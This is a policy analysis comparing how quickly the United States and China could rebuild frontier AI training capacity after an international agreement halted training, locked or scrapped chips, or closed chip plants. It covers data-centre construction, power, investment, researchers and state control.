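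The 4-month figure almost certainly refers to the first Colossus. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* reports that the company filled a disused appliance factory in Memphis with 100,000 graphics processors in 122 days. The building already existed, and the cluster had less than a tenth of the computing power that Colossus 2 has now. The figure is therefore a better guide to refilling an emptied data centre than to building a new one.

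The best-documented Chinese case is Horinger, where construction started in October 2023.

| Site and stage | Months from start | IT power, in megawatts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, factory filled with chips | 4 | not given | about 100,000 |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | 8 | 239 | 278,000 |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 15 | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| Horinger, first building | 20 | 42 | 19,000 |
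| Horinger, three buildings, August 2026 | 34 | 170 | 81,000 |

Colossus 2, in the United States, gained about 60 megawatts (MW) of IT power a month on average, while Horinger, in China, gained about 5 MW. These rates are hard to reconcile with a warning from Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of Nvidia, that China builds data centres much faster than the United States. TechRadar's *They can build a hospital in a weekend* takes its title from his remark. Huang also had a commercial interest in the debate over how America should compete with China, because Nvidia wanted to sell chips in China.

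Still, Horinger provides little evidence of how fast China could build in an emergency. One of its buildings was structurally complete in February 2025, apart from a few cooling towers, but Epoch AI did not judge it operational until May 2026. Racks in the surrounding development zone are reportedly only about 76 per cent occupied. Huawei is short of chips, so it has had little reason to rush its buildings. Epoch does not offer this explanation, but it fits the evidence better than an inability to build. Epoch also reports no delay in connecting Horinger to the grid, although satellite images might not reveal one.

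Huawei's campus at Wuhu was only slightly quicker, taking an estimated 550 days to bring a similar building into full operation. The data centre that DeepSeek is building at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, will be a better test of Chinese construction. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of about 1 GW that could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. The site is part of a national programme to move computing to western regions with cheaper electricity. The United States has a demonstrated lead in building speed, and China's potential will remain mostly conjecture until a site of this size is running.

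### Power for a million chips

The power needed for 1 million H100-equivalents depends on which chips provide them. At Colossus 2, which uses Nvidia's B200 and B300, 946 MW of IT power supports 1.112 million H100-equivalents, or 0.85 kilowatts (kW) each. At Horinger, which uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, 170 MW supports 81,000, or 2.1 kW each. These figures include the servers around the chips. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other losses typically add another 30 per cent.

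The newer Ascend 950DT does worse on this measure. Epoch AI expects the next building under construction at Horinger to add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 MW when the company fills it with these chips, or 3.6 kW per H100-equivalent.

| Chips | IT power per H100-equivalent | IT power for 1 million | With cooling and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | 0.85 kW | 0.85 GW | 1.1 GW |
| Ascend 910B and 910C | 2.1 kW | 2.1 GW | 2.7 GW |
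| Ascend 950DT (projected) | 3.6 kW | 3.6 GW | 4.7 GW |

The H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic speed, so it doesn't account for the 950DT's memory or its connections to other chips. The power estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). Even if the estimates for Colossus 2 and Horinger were off by that much in opposite directions, Nvidia's chips would still be more efficient.

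China could easily supply the extra power. At its 2025 pace, it builds enough wind and solar in one or two weeks to supply about 2.7 GW, the figure in the second row, allowing for the low average output of those plants. A frontier training run may soon need more. In late 2025, Epoch expected that the largest run two years later could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which would take about 2.8 GW with Nvidia's chips and 7 to 12 GW with Huawei's. The Electric Power Research Institute projects that a single run will need 4 to 14 GW in 2030. If the two countries signed an agreement around then and the old American sites were gone, the United States might have to add considerably to its grid to regain the old frontier. China could probably power such a run with one year's new plants, even though its own chips need more electricity.

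### Where cheap power stops helping

Huawei already uses power to make up for weaker chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910C chips and outperforms a comparable Nvidia system while drawing about four times as much power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. The research firm SemiAnalysis considers this a sensible design for a country with plentiful electricity, because engineers can accept lower efficiency and connect more chips if power is not a constraint.

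But this only works if there are more chips to connect. China would need about 2 million Ascend 950DTs to get 1 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei would take six years to make them at its 2026 rate of about 320,000 a year. One year's output would draw less than 1 GW, and the Ulanqab site alone could eventually hold all of it. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the chips there, and TechNode (2026) reports that the timing depends on Huawei's production capacity. DeepSeek intends to use them to serve its models and has no current plans to use them for training.

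Less efficient chips also raise the cost of buildings, transformers and cooling plants, which have to grow with the power they handle. Epoch estimates capital costs of about $32,000 per H100-equivalent at Colossus 2 and $79,000 at Horinger. Part of the difference comes from the chips themselves, and even free electricity would not close a gap that large.

The United States has the reverse problem. If Nvidia's expected 2026 output of 23 million H100-equivalents all went to new sites, it would need about 25 GW, including cooling. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have about 20 GW in total on the same basis. If an agreement dismantled data centres but left chip production alone, the United States would therefore be limited by its main weakness, because it could make chips faster than it could connect them to power. China would have power and construction workers available but too few chips to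 use them.

China's advantage in power would also grow if its chip production grew. At Horinger's efficiency, the 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Huawei's 2030 output would need 33 to 49 GW. China added more than twice that much capacity, excluding wind and solar, in the twelve months to October 2026. The United States would need 13 to 20 GW for the same computing power, but on present evidence it would have more trouble finding that supply.

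### The Texas pause and other delays

Some of America's delays result from decisions that a government could reverse. In August 2026 Texas halted new approvals for data centres to connect to its grid, pending an audit. Texas has 15 of the large AI sites that Epoch tracks, more than any other state. New York has paused permits for the largest new data centres, and the Institute for Progress counts fourteen states considering a moratorium. In a recent Gallup poll, a large majority of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area.

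A pause on new approvals, like the one in Texas, need not affect data centres that are already connected to the grid, so it would do little to slow a restart after a shallow limit. It would matter if the agreement had dismantled the old sites or if their owners had given up their connections. Even then, a state government alarmed by a Chinese breakout could end the pause in a day, and Washington would presumably press it to do so. Public opposition would make ending the pause harder in a slow-moving dispute than in an acute crisis.

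The Institute for Progress calls the long waits for power plants and transmission lines policy choices rather than physical limits. That is true of delays from permits and lawsuits, but less true of delays from equipment and construction. The Ohio utility AEP paused data-centre connections, partly because, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, developers can build data centres much faster than anyone can build the power infrastructure for them. Meta even put up large tents for its chips at its Ohio site. If the lines cannot carry the load, an order to connect a site will not help unless other customers use less.

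A data centre that agrees to cut its consumption when the grid is full can connect before all the new lines and other upgrades are finished. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for large customers of this kind. The order does not cover the Texas operator. In a crisis, a government could also give AI priority over other industries. A rushed restart might then take months instead of years, but only at sites that already had transformers and cooling or could take them from other users.

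## How do capital, talent and government control compare?

A government that decides to rebuild has to pay for the work, staff it and get private companies to cooperate. The United States has much more private money. China trains a growing share of the world's AI researchers, and its government faces fewer legal obstacles to giving companies orders. After several years of limits, though, investors might have gone elsewhere and researchers might be out of practice, so today's figures are only a starting point for estimating how the two countries would compare.

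### Spending in 2026

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital goods in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year, with $220 billion from Amazon, about $200 billion from Google, $170 billion from Microsoft and about $140 billion from Meta. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, and some pays for buildings abroad. Goldman Sachs adjusts for this, adds other companies' investment, and estimates AI investment inside the United States at $581 billion.

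Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. Rhodium Group's *Examining China’s AI Financing*, a survey of internet companies, telecoms operators, AI laboratories and data-centre firms, projects that they will invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, and $193 billion in 2027. The rating agency Moody's has nearly the same figure for 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports a broader estimate, which includes the cost of training and running models, by a research team affiliated with the think tank China Finance 40 Forum.

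| Estimate for 2026 | United States | China | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure (Rhodium Group) | about $800 billion | $139 billion | 17% |
| Large technology companies (Moody's) | over $785 billion | about $140 billion | 18% |
| All domestic AI spending (China Finance 40 Forum) | $840 billion | $220 billion | 26% |

The think tank also calculates that China's share falls to one-eighth when it counts only the biggest technology firms. Most newspapers use this comparison, but it leaves out a good deal of Chinese spending.

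The gap in spending probably understates the American lead in AI computing, even though building is cheaper in China. At Epoch AI's capital costs for Colossus 2 and Horinger, $730 billion would buy about 23 million H100-equivalents in the United States, while $139 billion would buy 1.8 million in China. That is a lead of thirteen to one in computing power, compared with five to one in spending. The calculation is crude, since Chinese firms also buy Nvidia chips, but it is hard to doubt that the lead is larger in computing power than in spending. Goldman Sachs, in a note summarised in Wallstreetcn's *AI大战*, makes the point that dollar figures might mislead because of China's lower building costs. It adds that by mid-2025 China had 60 per cent as much data-centre capacity as the United States, but that figure covers data centres of every kind.

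State money narrows the gap only a little. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported a Chinese plan to invest 2 trillion yuan in data centres over five years. Trivium China (2026) noted that officials had announced the figure 18 months earlier and that it comes to only about $60 billion a year. Even if none of that overlapped with the company figures, China's total would be about $200 billion, a quarter of the American total. Chinese government venture funds have put $912 billion into strategic industries over a decade, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, but AI is only one of those industries.

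### Money during a long halt

Private investors leave a sector when they no longer expect a return, and they have recently been nervous. In October 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day after reporting slower advertising growth (Love and Soper, 2026, *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth*). In Hong Kong, shares in the AI laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu have fallen to about a tenth of their peak (City News Service, *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*). An agreement banning these companies' next product would be much worse news for investors than slower advertising growth.

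Alibaba is a small example of how investment reacts to limits. In September it planned to expand to more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, as The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* reports. Two months later its chief executive said changing government rules on computing might lead it to lower its long-term targets and investment plan. He called this a preliminary assessment, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026), a Chinese press report on the company's results. Alibaba still expects 2027 and early 2028 to be its heaviest spending years.

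The United States relies more on investors of this kind. American AI companies raised $175 billion in venture capital in 2025 and Chinese ones $6 billion, according to figures from the Chinese investment bank CICC in The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026). A laboratory whose only business is frontier AI might not survive a five-year halt. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft probably would, because they would still have their shops, advertising and ordinary cloud services. The combined free cash flow of these four companies and Oracle, the money left after investment, was $191 billion in 2025 but only $14 billion in the first half of 2026. They covered the shortfall with $163 billion of net new debt in those six months. A halt would leave them with debts on idle buildings, but they would keep a large income and save most of what they now spend on AI, so money would hardly be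 their main problem if a restart came.

A state can pay to keep capacity idle even when nobody expects a profit. In China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race*, a Chinese commentator claims that the country's policy banks and state funds supply "patient capital" for AI that a market would not. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* finds that state support has so far been heaviest in semiconductors, and Rhodium expects new state money to keep going there rather than to frontier laboratories. This support would help China recover from a deep limit, when chip production is the likely bottleneck. It would help less after a shallow limit, because Chinese laboratories depend on the stock market and on parent companies that also have negative cash flow.

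The Chinese state has its own financial limits. Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* describes a private venture-capital sector that has collapsed since 2021, with state-backed investors only partly filling the gap. Counting state-owned companies, the state supplied 78 per cent of the money in venture-capital funds in 2023. Many state-backed funds depend on tax revenue and land sales, which fall in a slowdown. Democracies can also pay for idle capacity. In 1948 the US Congress created a National Industrial Reserve of government-owned plants and machine tools, which were kept ready for another war. Whether Congress would do the same for AI under an agreement meant to prevent a restart is an open political question.

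ChinaTechNews' *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) reports that Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium's survey, thinks financing constraints will probably be more decisive for China than chip controls in the long run. DeepSeek's founder has said that the company cannot afford to train the largest models, according to Stan's *China's AI financing gap* (2026). Both statements concern companies that compete year after year and have to earn their money back. In an emergency the government could pay, and the shortage of chips would be the first constraint.

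### Where AI researchers train and work

Most studies of AI talent count researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and use the country of their first degree as a rough guide to origin. In 2019, 29 per cent of these researchers came from China and 20 per cent from the United States, but 59 per cent worked at American institutions and only 11 per cent at Chinese ones. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* repeated the count for 2022 and found that the share working at American institutions had fallen to 42 per cent, while the share at Chinese ones had risen to 28 per cent. For 2025, City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites data from The Economist showing that half of all presenting researchers had begun their careers in China.

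These figures describe open research, and frontier laboratories publish only part of what they do. A conference paper is also weak evidence that its author can keep a training run going on 100,000 chips. The figures show a clear trend towards China in the supply of researchers, but they measure the ability to build frontier models only indirectly.

Chinese researchers who have already moved to the United States mostly stay. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) identified 100 researchers, from a sample of 675 NeurIPS 2019 authors, who had a first degree from China and worked at an American institution. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to China and 3 had gone to other countries. Those who went to China were unusually influential, and include Yang Zhilin, who founded the laboratory Moonshot AI.

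China can staff a leading AI laboratory largely with people who never left the country. *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, traces the careers of the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Of those who had moved between countries, 70 per cent ended up in China. Johnston and Zegart conclude that American institutions train researchers who then leave. But the study can't show how often Chinese researchers go home, because a sample of people who wrote papers for a Chinese company was always going to include many who had returned and few who had stayed in America.

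Six years may also be too short to see who stays. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas* follows 10,969 researchers through their profiles on OpenReview, a website conferences use to review papers, and finds that those who return to China tend to do so seven to ten years after their doctorate. The annual number of new doctorates in its data grew almost eightfold between 2015 and 2023, so most of these researchers have yet to reach that point. An agreement signed now would be in force while they decide whether to return, and would close the American laboratories that give many of them a reason to stay.

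### Chip engineers

The evidence on chip engineers is thinner and older. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that about 40 per cent of highly skilled semiconductor workers in the United States came from abroad, most often from India, then China. ICAS's *Coming Home* describes two engineers, Wang Huanyu and Kong Long, who left Apple's chip programmes and now teach chip design at Chinese universities. Two cases do not establish a trend, though one experienced teacher can pass on a lot of knowledge.

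CSET's *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* finds that when chip plants fill production-line jobs, formal education is often less of a problem than finding people with experience in the particular work and keeping them in demanding conditions. A government can fund more degrees in a crisis, but new graduates would still have to learn on the machines. This is one more reason the United States depends on Taiwan, where most of the experienced staff work.

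### Foreign staff in a crisis

In 2019, 27 per cent of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, and 31 per cent had one from the United States. A crisis with China would put the researchers with Chinese degrees in a difficult position. Even in peacetime, 42 per cent of Chinese university researchers in the United States felt that the government had racially profiled them, according to a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite.

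In 2026 the US government used export-control law to bar "foreign nationals" from using Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. If a similar order applied to a laboratory's staff during a restart, the laboratory could lose much of its workforce when it needed them most. The government could make exceptions, as it did for Enrico Fermi, who worked on the atomic bomb while he was still an Italian citizen and Italy was at war with the United States. But clearing thousands of people takes time, and some might prefer to leave.

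China would lose little in this way because it employs few foreign researchers. It has benefited from training abroad. The 80 DeepSeek authors with some American experience have more citations on average than their colleagues. Most of these 80 are already in China, so it would keep their knowledge in a crisis.

### Skills without practice

A frontier laboratory's code and documents survive a halt, but some knowledge, such as how to recognise that a training run is going wrong or which apparently sensible design failed last year, exists mainly in people. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews evidence that such knowledge moves between firms when engineers change jobs, and presumably it would also be lost if they left the field. During a long halt, teams would break up, experienced members would take other work, and nobody would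 train their successors.

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly frontier AI skills fade, and frontier work has never stopped long enough for anyone to do so. The closest evidence is about recruitment. *When Protectionism Kills Talent* (Canayaz, Erel and Gurun, 2024) examines the American semiconductor industry after the trade restrictions that began in 2018. Hiring of domestic workers fell, especially in junior positions, and students with chip skills moved towards other careers. A ban on frontier AI would be a much bigger shock, so a country could lose most of a generation of new specialists during a halt of five or ten years, even if its existing specialists forgot nothing.

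The United States probably has more to lose, because its companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so their staff have more practice with very large training runs. Their engineers could also easily find well-paid work in other industries or countries. In Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?*, AI policy analyst Dean Ball asks whether a US–China pause would require Washington to revoke the passports of AI researchers and chip engineers and stop investors from funding laboratories elsewhere, measures he notes are typical of autocratic regimes. Without them, some of the talent and capital the United States would need to rebuild frontier AI might move abroad during the agreement, although an engineer in London would be easier to recall than one in Shanghai.

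China could keep a team together in a state institute and restrict its members' travel. The team could still lose its skills, since people forget things even while employed. A smaller group of veterans might be enough to rebuild frontier AI, because they would already know it was possible and would have better algorithms if research had continued.

Skills in chip production should last longer in both countries if an agreement bans only AI chips. Chip plants would keep making other products, and Nvidia's designers could work on graphics processors for games. A limit that closed the chip plants would stop staff from practising these skills. For the United States, this loss would occur mostly in allied countries, where the US government cannot pay staff to stay without the host country's consent.

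### Orders to private companies

The figures for spending and researchers' careers are based on counts. Claims about government control rest mostly on laws, official plans and the nature of each regime, because neither government has tried to rebuild a dismantled AI industry.

The US government's main instrument of control is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It allows the president to make companies accept government orders and fill them first, to allocate materials and facilities, and to offer loans or promise purchases so that firms expand production. In 2020 President Trump used it to direct General Motors to make ventilators. In a restart, the government could give one laboratory first claim on Nvidia's chips or on gas turbines that other customers had ordered. But the Act's priority powers exclude employment contracts, so the president could not use them to assign researchers. They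 also do not reach TSMC's plants in Taiwan. The president can also declare a national emergency and block financial dealings with foreigners, but this is more useful for keeping money in the country than for getting anything built.

China's government combines long-term plans with direct influence inside companies. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) describes a "new national system" that brings together state institutions, elite laboratories and firms, and an AI action plan with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. According to RAND, the Communist Party has reorganised institutions, finance and corporate governance to direct resources to priority industries. In 2021, for example, a state-backed fund took 1 per cent of an important ByteDance subsidiary and a seat on its board. A 2010 mobilisation law allows the government to requisition civilian property in an emergency. Press reports in early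 2025 said that officials had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports.

Beijing has shown that it can stop companies from doing things, most recently by holding back H200 imports. A restart requires getting companies to act, and Beijing's record on that is less clear. ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants* discusses a Chinese article that accuses companies such as Tencent of spending their profits on share buybacks and dividends while using American export controls as an excuse for low investment. If that were right, it would suggest that Beijing had little power over their spending. Rhodium instead attributes Tencent's low spending in 2025 to the chip shortage, which fits later events better. When supply improved in 2026, Tencent invested 81.4 billion yuan in a single quarter, more than in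 the whole previous year. Chinese companies appear willing to spend without a government order if they can get chips.

### Courts, agencies and local officials

American companies can challenge an order in court. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later. A delay of that length would matter to a country trying to rebuild in nine months. But Truman acted without authority from Congress, and a president relying on the Defense Production Act would be in a stronger legal position. Many firms would also cooperate voluntarily, since a restart would restore their most valuable business.

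Authority within the American government is divided as well. Asia Society's study finds that the agencies with the power to make decisions about frontier models are not the ones that understand them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more experience of testing frontier models than any other federal body, but it cannot license them or control their release. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new head after four days. The executive order of June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release, but only if the developer agrees. Senior officials also change with each administration, and at least one new president would probably inherit any restart plan during a ten-year agreement.

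The same study finds similar problems in China, where several ministries, the security services and the army all have a stake in AI but none is clearly responsible for evaluating frontier risks. However, the study deals mainly with testing models and holding talks, and a government that struggles with both might still be able to build data centres effectively.

Local officials have often disobeyed Beijing when obedience would hurt local industry. In the 2010s some tampered with air-pollution monitors, and enforcement improved after the central government sent its own inspectors. Local officials would want to take part in a restart, but each province might build its own computing centre, which would waste the few available chips by scattering them. The government's venture funds already spread their money across poorer regions, and in November 2026 an official Party publication warned against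 building data centres without enough demand, according to Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026). Underused data centres are a bad investment today, but the largest of them could be useful after an agreement that had destroyed only chips.

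## Which country would rebuild faster under shallow and deep limits?

The United States would probably rebuild faster than China after a halt to training, and also after an agreement that scrapped AI chips but spared the factories. Its lead in time would be much smaller than its lead in chips. If a war stopped Taiwan's factories, it would be uncertain which country would rebuild first once the chips were gone. If a limit closed chip plants everywhere, the result would depend on whose plants reopened first, which nobody has estimated. The calculations behind these judgements are illustrative. They combine published figures with simple assumptions, and are a better guide to which inputs matter than to dates.

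### When the chips survive

If an agreement leaves the chips in place, a state has to finish its preparations, which can run side by side, and then train a model:

reconstitution time = longest preparation delay + training time

The target here is a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, the largest for which Epoch AI had published an estimate by September 2025. The H100 is rated at 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If a run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run then takes 475,000 H100-months, which could mean 475,000 chips for one month or 47,500 chips for ten.

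American companies could supply this quickly. Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, would need 13 days. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025 and used roughly half for research and training. That half could finish in 17 days. A restart today would probably be faster, since the American stock has kept growing. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026), most of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading laboratories. The US government could therefore also borrow chips from cloud providers.

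Reaching the 2026 frontier may take far more than 5 × 10^26 operations. The developers of the leading closed models have not published how much computation they used this year, so a second target ten times as large is a useful check. It requires 4.75 million H100-months, which would take Colossus 2 4.3 months and OpenAI's research share at the end of 2025 5.6 months. The larger target can also represent a smaller final run plus the experiments leading up to it, which a laboratory would have to repeat if it had lost their results.

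In China, training time depends on how many chips one project can use. Horinger, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, would need about 6 months for the smaller run and almost 5 years for the larger one. A cluster of 600,000 would need less than a month for the smaller run and 8 months for the larger one. China has that many H200s waiting in Hong Kong, but it would first have to bring the chips together or link distant sites. Huawei's software is also a handicap. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips probably fall further short of their rated speed in practice than Nvidia's do. If they did only half as much useful work, training would take twice as long.

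### When factories have to replace the chips

After an agreement that has scrapped the chips, computing power returns gradually. Suppose that factories deliver *r* H100-equivalents a month and each one starts work on arrival. After *t* months the state has *rt* chips. The average number at work over that time is half as many, so the accumulated computation is ½*rt*². Setting this equal to the computation needed, *C*, and solving for time gives:

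reconstitution time = restart delay + √(2*C* ÷ *r*)

For the smaller run, *C* is 475,000 H100-months. If a country produces 100,000 H100-equivalents a month, the run takes about 3.1 months. At 10,000 a month, it takes about 9.7. A tenfold gap in output becomes a roughly threefold gap in time because the slower producer's early chips keep running while it makes more.

The same rule shrinks the real American lead, so Nvidia's 25-fold lead over Huawei in 2026 output becomes a fivefold lead in time. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the gap in output would be nearly 200-fold. The rule reduces that gap to fourteenfold in time. CFR's output figures are close to the 25-fold gap. Even on aggressive assumptions about Huawei's factories, it would make 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

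| Output | H100-equivalents a month | Months for 5 × 10^26 | Months for 5 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2026 | 1,900,000 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Huawei, 2026, all sources of memory | 73,000 | 3.6 | 11.4 |
| Huawei, all chips with Chinese memory | 42,000 | 4.8 | 15.1 |
| Huawei, training chips with Chinese memory | 10,000 | 9.7 | 30.8 |

The American figures leave out Google's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Huawei will make all year. At that rate, Google's chips alone could complete the smaller run in 1.2 months.

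A laboratory might collect chips for a while and then train on a fixed number, since in practice it would not start a large run on the first few chips and keep adding more. The quickest split is half the time collecting and half training, which takes 2√(*C* ÷ *r*) in total, or about 1.4 times the duration given by the formula above. Plants may also need time to reach full output. If production starts at zero and climbs steadily to its 2026 level over a year, the smaller run takes 2.6 months instead of 0.7 with Nvidia's output, and 7.8 instead of 3.6 with Huawei's. The ratio between the two countries falls, but the difference in months grows.

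Both countries would also face a restart delay. A chip takes about five months to make and then has to be installed and brought online, as Epoch AI notes. If installation takes one to three months, the delay is 6 to 8 months in both countries, provided that the plants have stayed open and the old data centres still exist. For the United States, this is far longer than the time the new chips would need to do the work.

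### The four depths compared

The next table applies these rules to each depth of limit. The main figures are the months needed to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, and the figures in brackets are for a run ten times as large. Where the chips survive, both countries are assumed to need 1 to 3 months to reassemble teams and prepare data. Where factories have to replace the chips, China's monthly output ranges from 10,000 to 73,000 H100-equivalents.

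| What the agreement removed | United States | China | Binding input | What could reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 1–4 (5–9) | 2–9 (9–27) | US: preparation for the smaller run, training time for the larger. China: chips that can work together | China pools its best chips and Washington starts late |
| Access to the chips | 1–9 (5–11) | 2–22 (9–52) | Unlocking the chips or replacing them | China has hidden chips without locks |
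| The chips | 7–9 (8–11) | 10–22 (17–52) | US: time to make and install the first chips. China: memory | Taiwan's output stops, hidden chips survive, or the US loses its data centres |
| The chips and chip production | not known | not known | Reopening the plants | Chinese plants reopen first |

After a halt to training, the United States is ahead mainly because it has huge clusters ready to use. China's upper figure for the larger run assumes that it starts with Horinger and adds 10,000 chips a month, because no government would rely on one data centre for five years. At the lower end of the range, if China could use 600,000 good chips together, it would finish the smaller run about two weeks after the United States. If a court dispute then delayed the United States for as long as the one over Truman's seizure of the steel mills lasted, China would finish first.

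If an agreement locks the chips, each country can try to break the locks or make new chips, and will take whichever route is quicker. Its reconstitution time therefore falls between its time after a halt to training and its time after the chips are scrapped. The ranges are wide because nobody knows how long a good lock would hold out against a government that owns the building housing the chips and has plenty of engineers.

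Hidden chips would matter most here. The median estimate is that China has 660,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips, which would complete the smaller run in 3 weeks once they were in one place. A tenth of that number would need only 7 months. With a further 1 to 3 months of preparation, China would then finish at about the same time as an American programme that had to replace all its locked chips. So the United States could lose its lead under an agreement that locked every registered chip but missed a tenth of the smuggled ones.

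How many chips a state could hide is uncertain. *Is a pause enforceable?* puts the limit of detection at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner does not conceal them, and notes that concealment might raise it. A single undetected cluster of that size poses little threat because it would need about four years for the smaller run, but ten linked sites would need less than five months. Open data would not reveal them. The Federal Reserve has too little information about China to include it in its projection of planned clusters.

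If the chips were gone but the factories remained, the United States would finish the smaller run 3 to 13 months ahead of China, assuming both countries had the same restart delay and used the new chips in the same way. For the larger run, its lead would be 9 to 40 months. The lead grows because a larger run lengthens China's wait for memory but hardly changes the American time, most of which is a fixed delay. How unequal a limit on chips would be therefore depends on how much computation a frontier model now takes.

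The United States could lose much of this advantage if the data centres were dismantled too. On its actual schedule, Colossus 2 would have completed the smaller run about 9 months after construction began and the larger one after 15, but some American sites take far longer to build. Horinger is no evidence that China would do better, but China might finish first despite its lack of chips if it could build a large site in a year while American projects waited for turbines and transmission lines.

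The deepest limit adds the time needed to reopen the plants, and there is no good estimate of that time for either country. Scher and colleagues' "decade or more" applies to a country that has lost its supply chain as well as its chips. A plant that had only closed, with its machines in place and some of its staff nearby, should take much less time to reopen. By the previous calculation, the United States would keep its lead of 3 to 13 months if both supply chains reopened together, so China would have to reopen its plants earlier by more than that lead to finish rebuilding first. For the larger run, it would need a head start of 9 to 40 months.

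China could plausibly get such a head start, since Washington would have to wait for several foreign governments to reopen their plants. The outcome would also depend heavily on whether the agreement had destroyed all the EUV machines. If it had, TSMC would have to make advanced chips with older lithography, as SMIC already does, and Nvidia would lose much of its advantage in chip design until ASML could build more. But SMIC's machines are largely foreign, and it might be unable to restart idle equipment without parts and service from abroad. The evidence doesn't support a firm ranking at this depth.

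### If Taiwan's output stopped

The American figures so far assume that Taiwan is still supplying chips. As of January 2026, Taiwan supplied 94 per cent of US graphics processor imports, according to Chmura. Insurance Journal reports that TSMC earns 70 per cent of all contract chip manufacturers' revenue. The figures for the same four limits would be different if a war or blockade had cut off these supplies.

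In this case, the American range runs from about 58,000 H100-equivalents a month, the earlier estimate for plants on US soil, to 175,000 with South Korean plants included. China's range stays at 10,000 to 42,000 a month because smuggled memory would probably be harder to get in a war.

| What the agreement removed | United States | China | Probable order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 1–4 (5–9) | 2–9 (9–27) | United States first |
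| Access to the chips | 1–14 (5–26) | 2–22 (9–52) | Unclear if the locks hold |
| The chips | 8–14 (13–26) | 11–22 (21–52) | Unclear |
| The chips and chip production | not known | not known | Probably China |

A halt to training would leave both countries with their installed chips, so the same inputs as before would limit how fast each could rebuild, and it would take the same conditions to change which country is faster.

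If the agreement had scrapped the chips or locked them securely, the American range would still look somewhat better than the Chinese one. But the American range depends on dies from Arizona and South Korea reaching a packaging line outside Taiwan, and on Korean memory arriving on time. Packaging would limit how fast the United States could rebuild, and memory would limit China. If the United States needed more than about one to ten extra months to replace Taiwanese packaging, China would probably finish the smaller run first. This threshold is so uncertain because it depends on how many Chinese chips suit training and whether South Korea can help.

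*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that Chinese plants would be hard to stop. That seems right for plants that are already running, but the argument is weaker for a country restarting its plants after the deepest limit, when it would need many more parts and materials than usual. China is still more likely to rebuild faster in that case, because the United States would have lost both the engineers and the factories on which its lead depended. American bombing of Chinese plants, or an effective blockade of their supplies, could reverse that.

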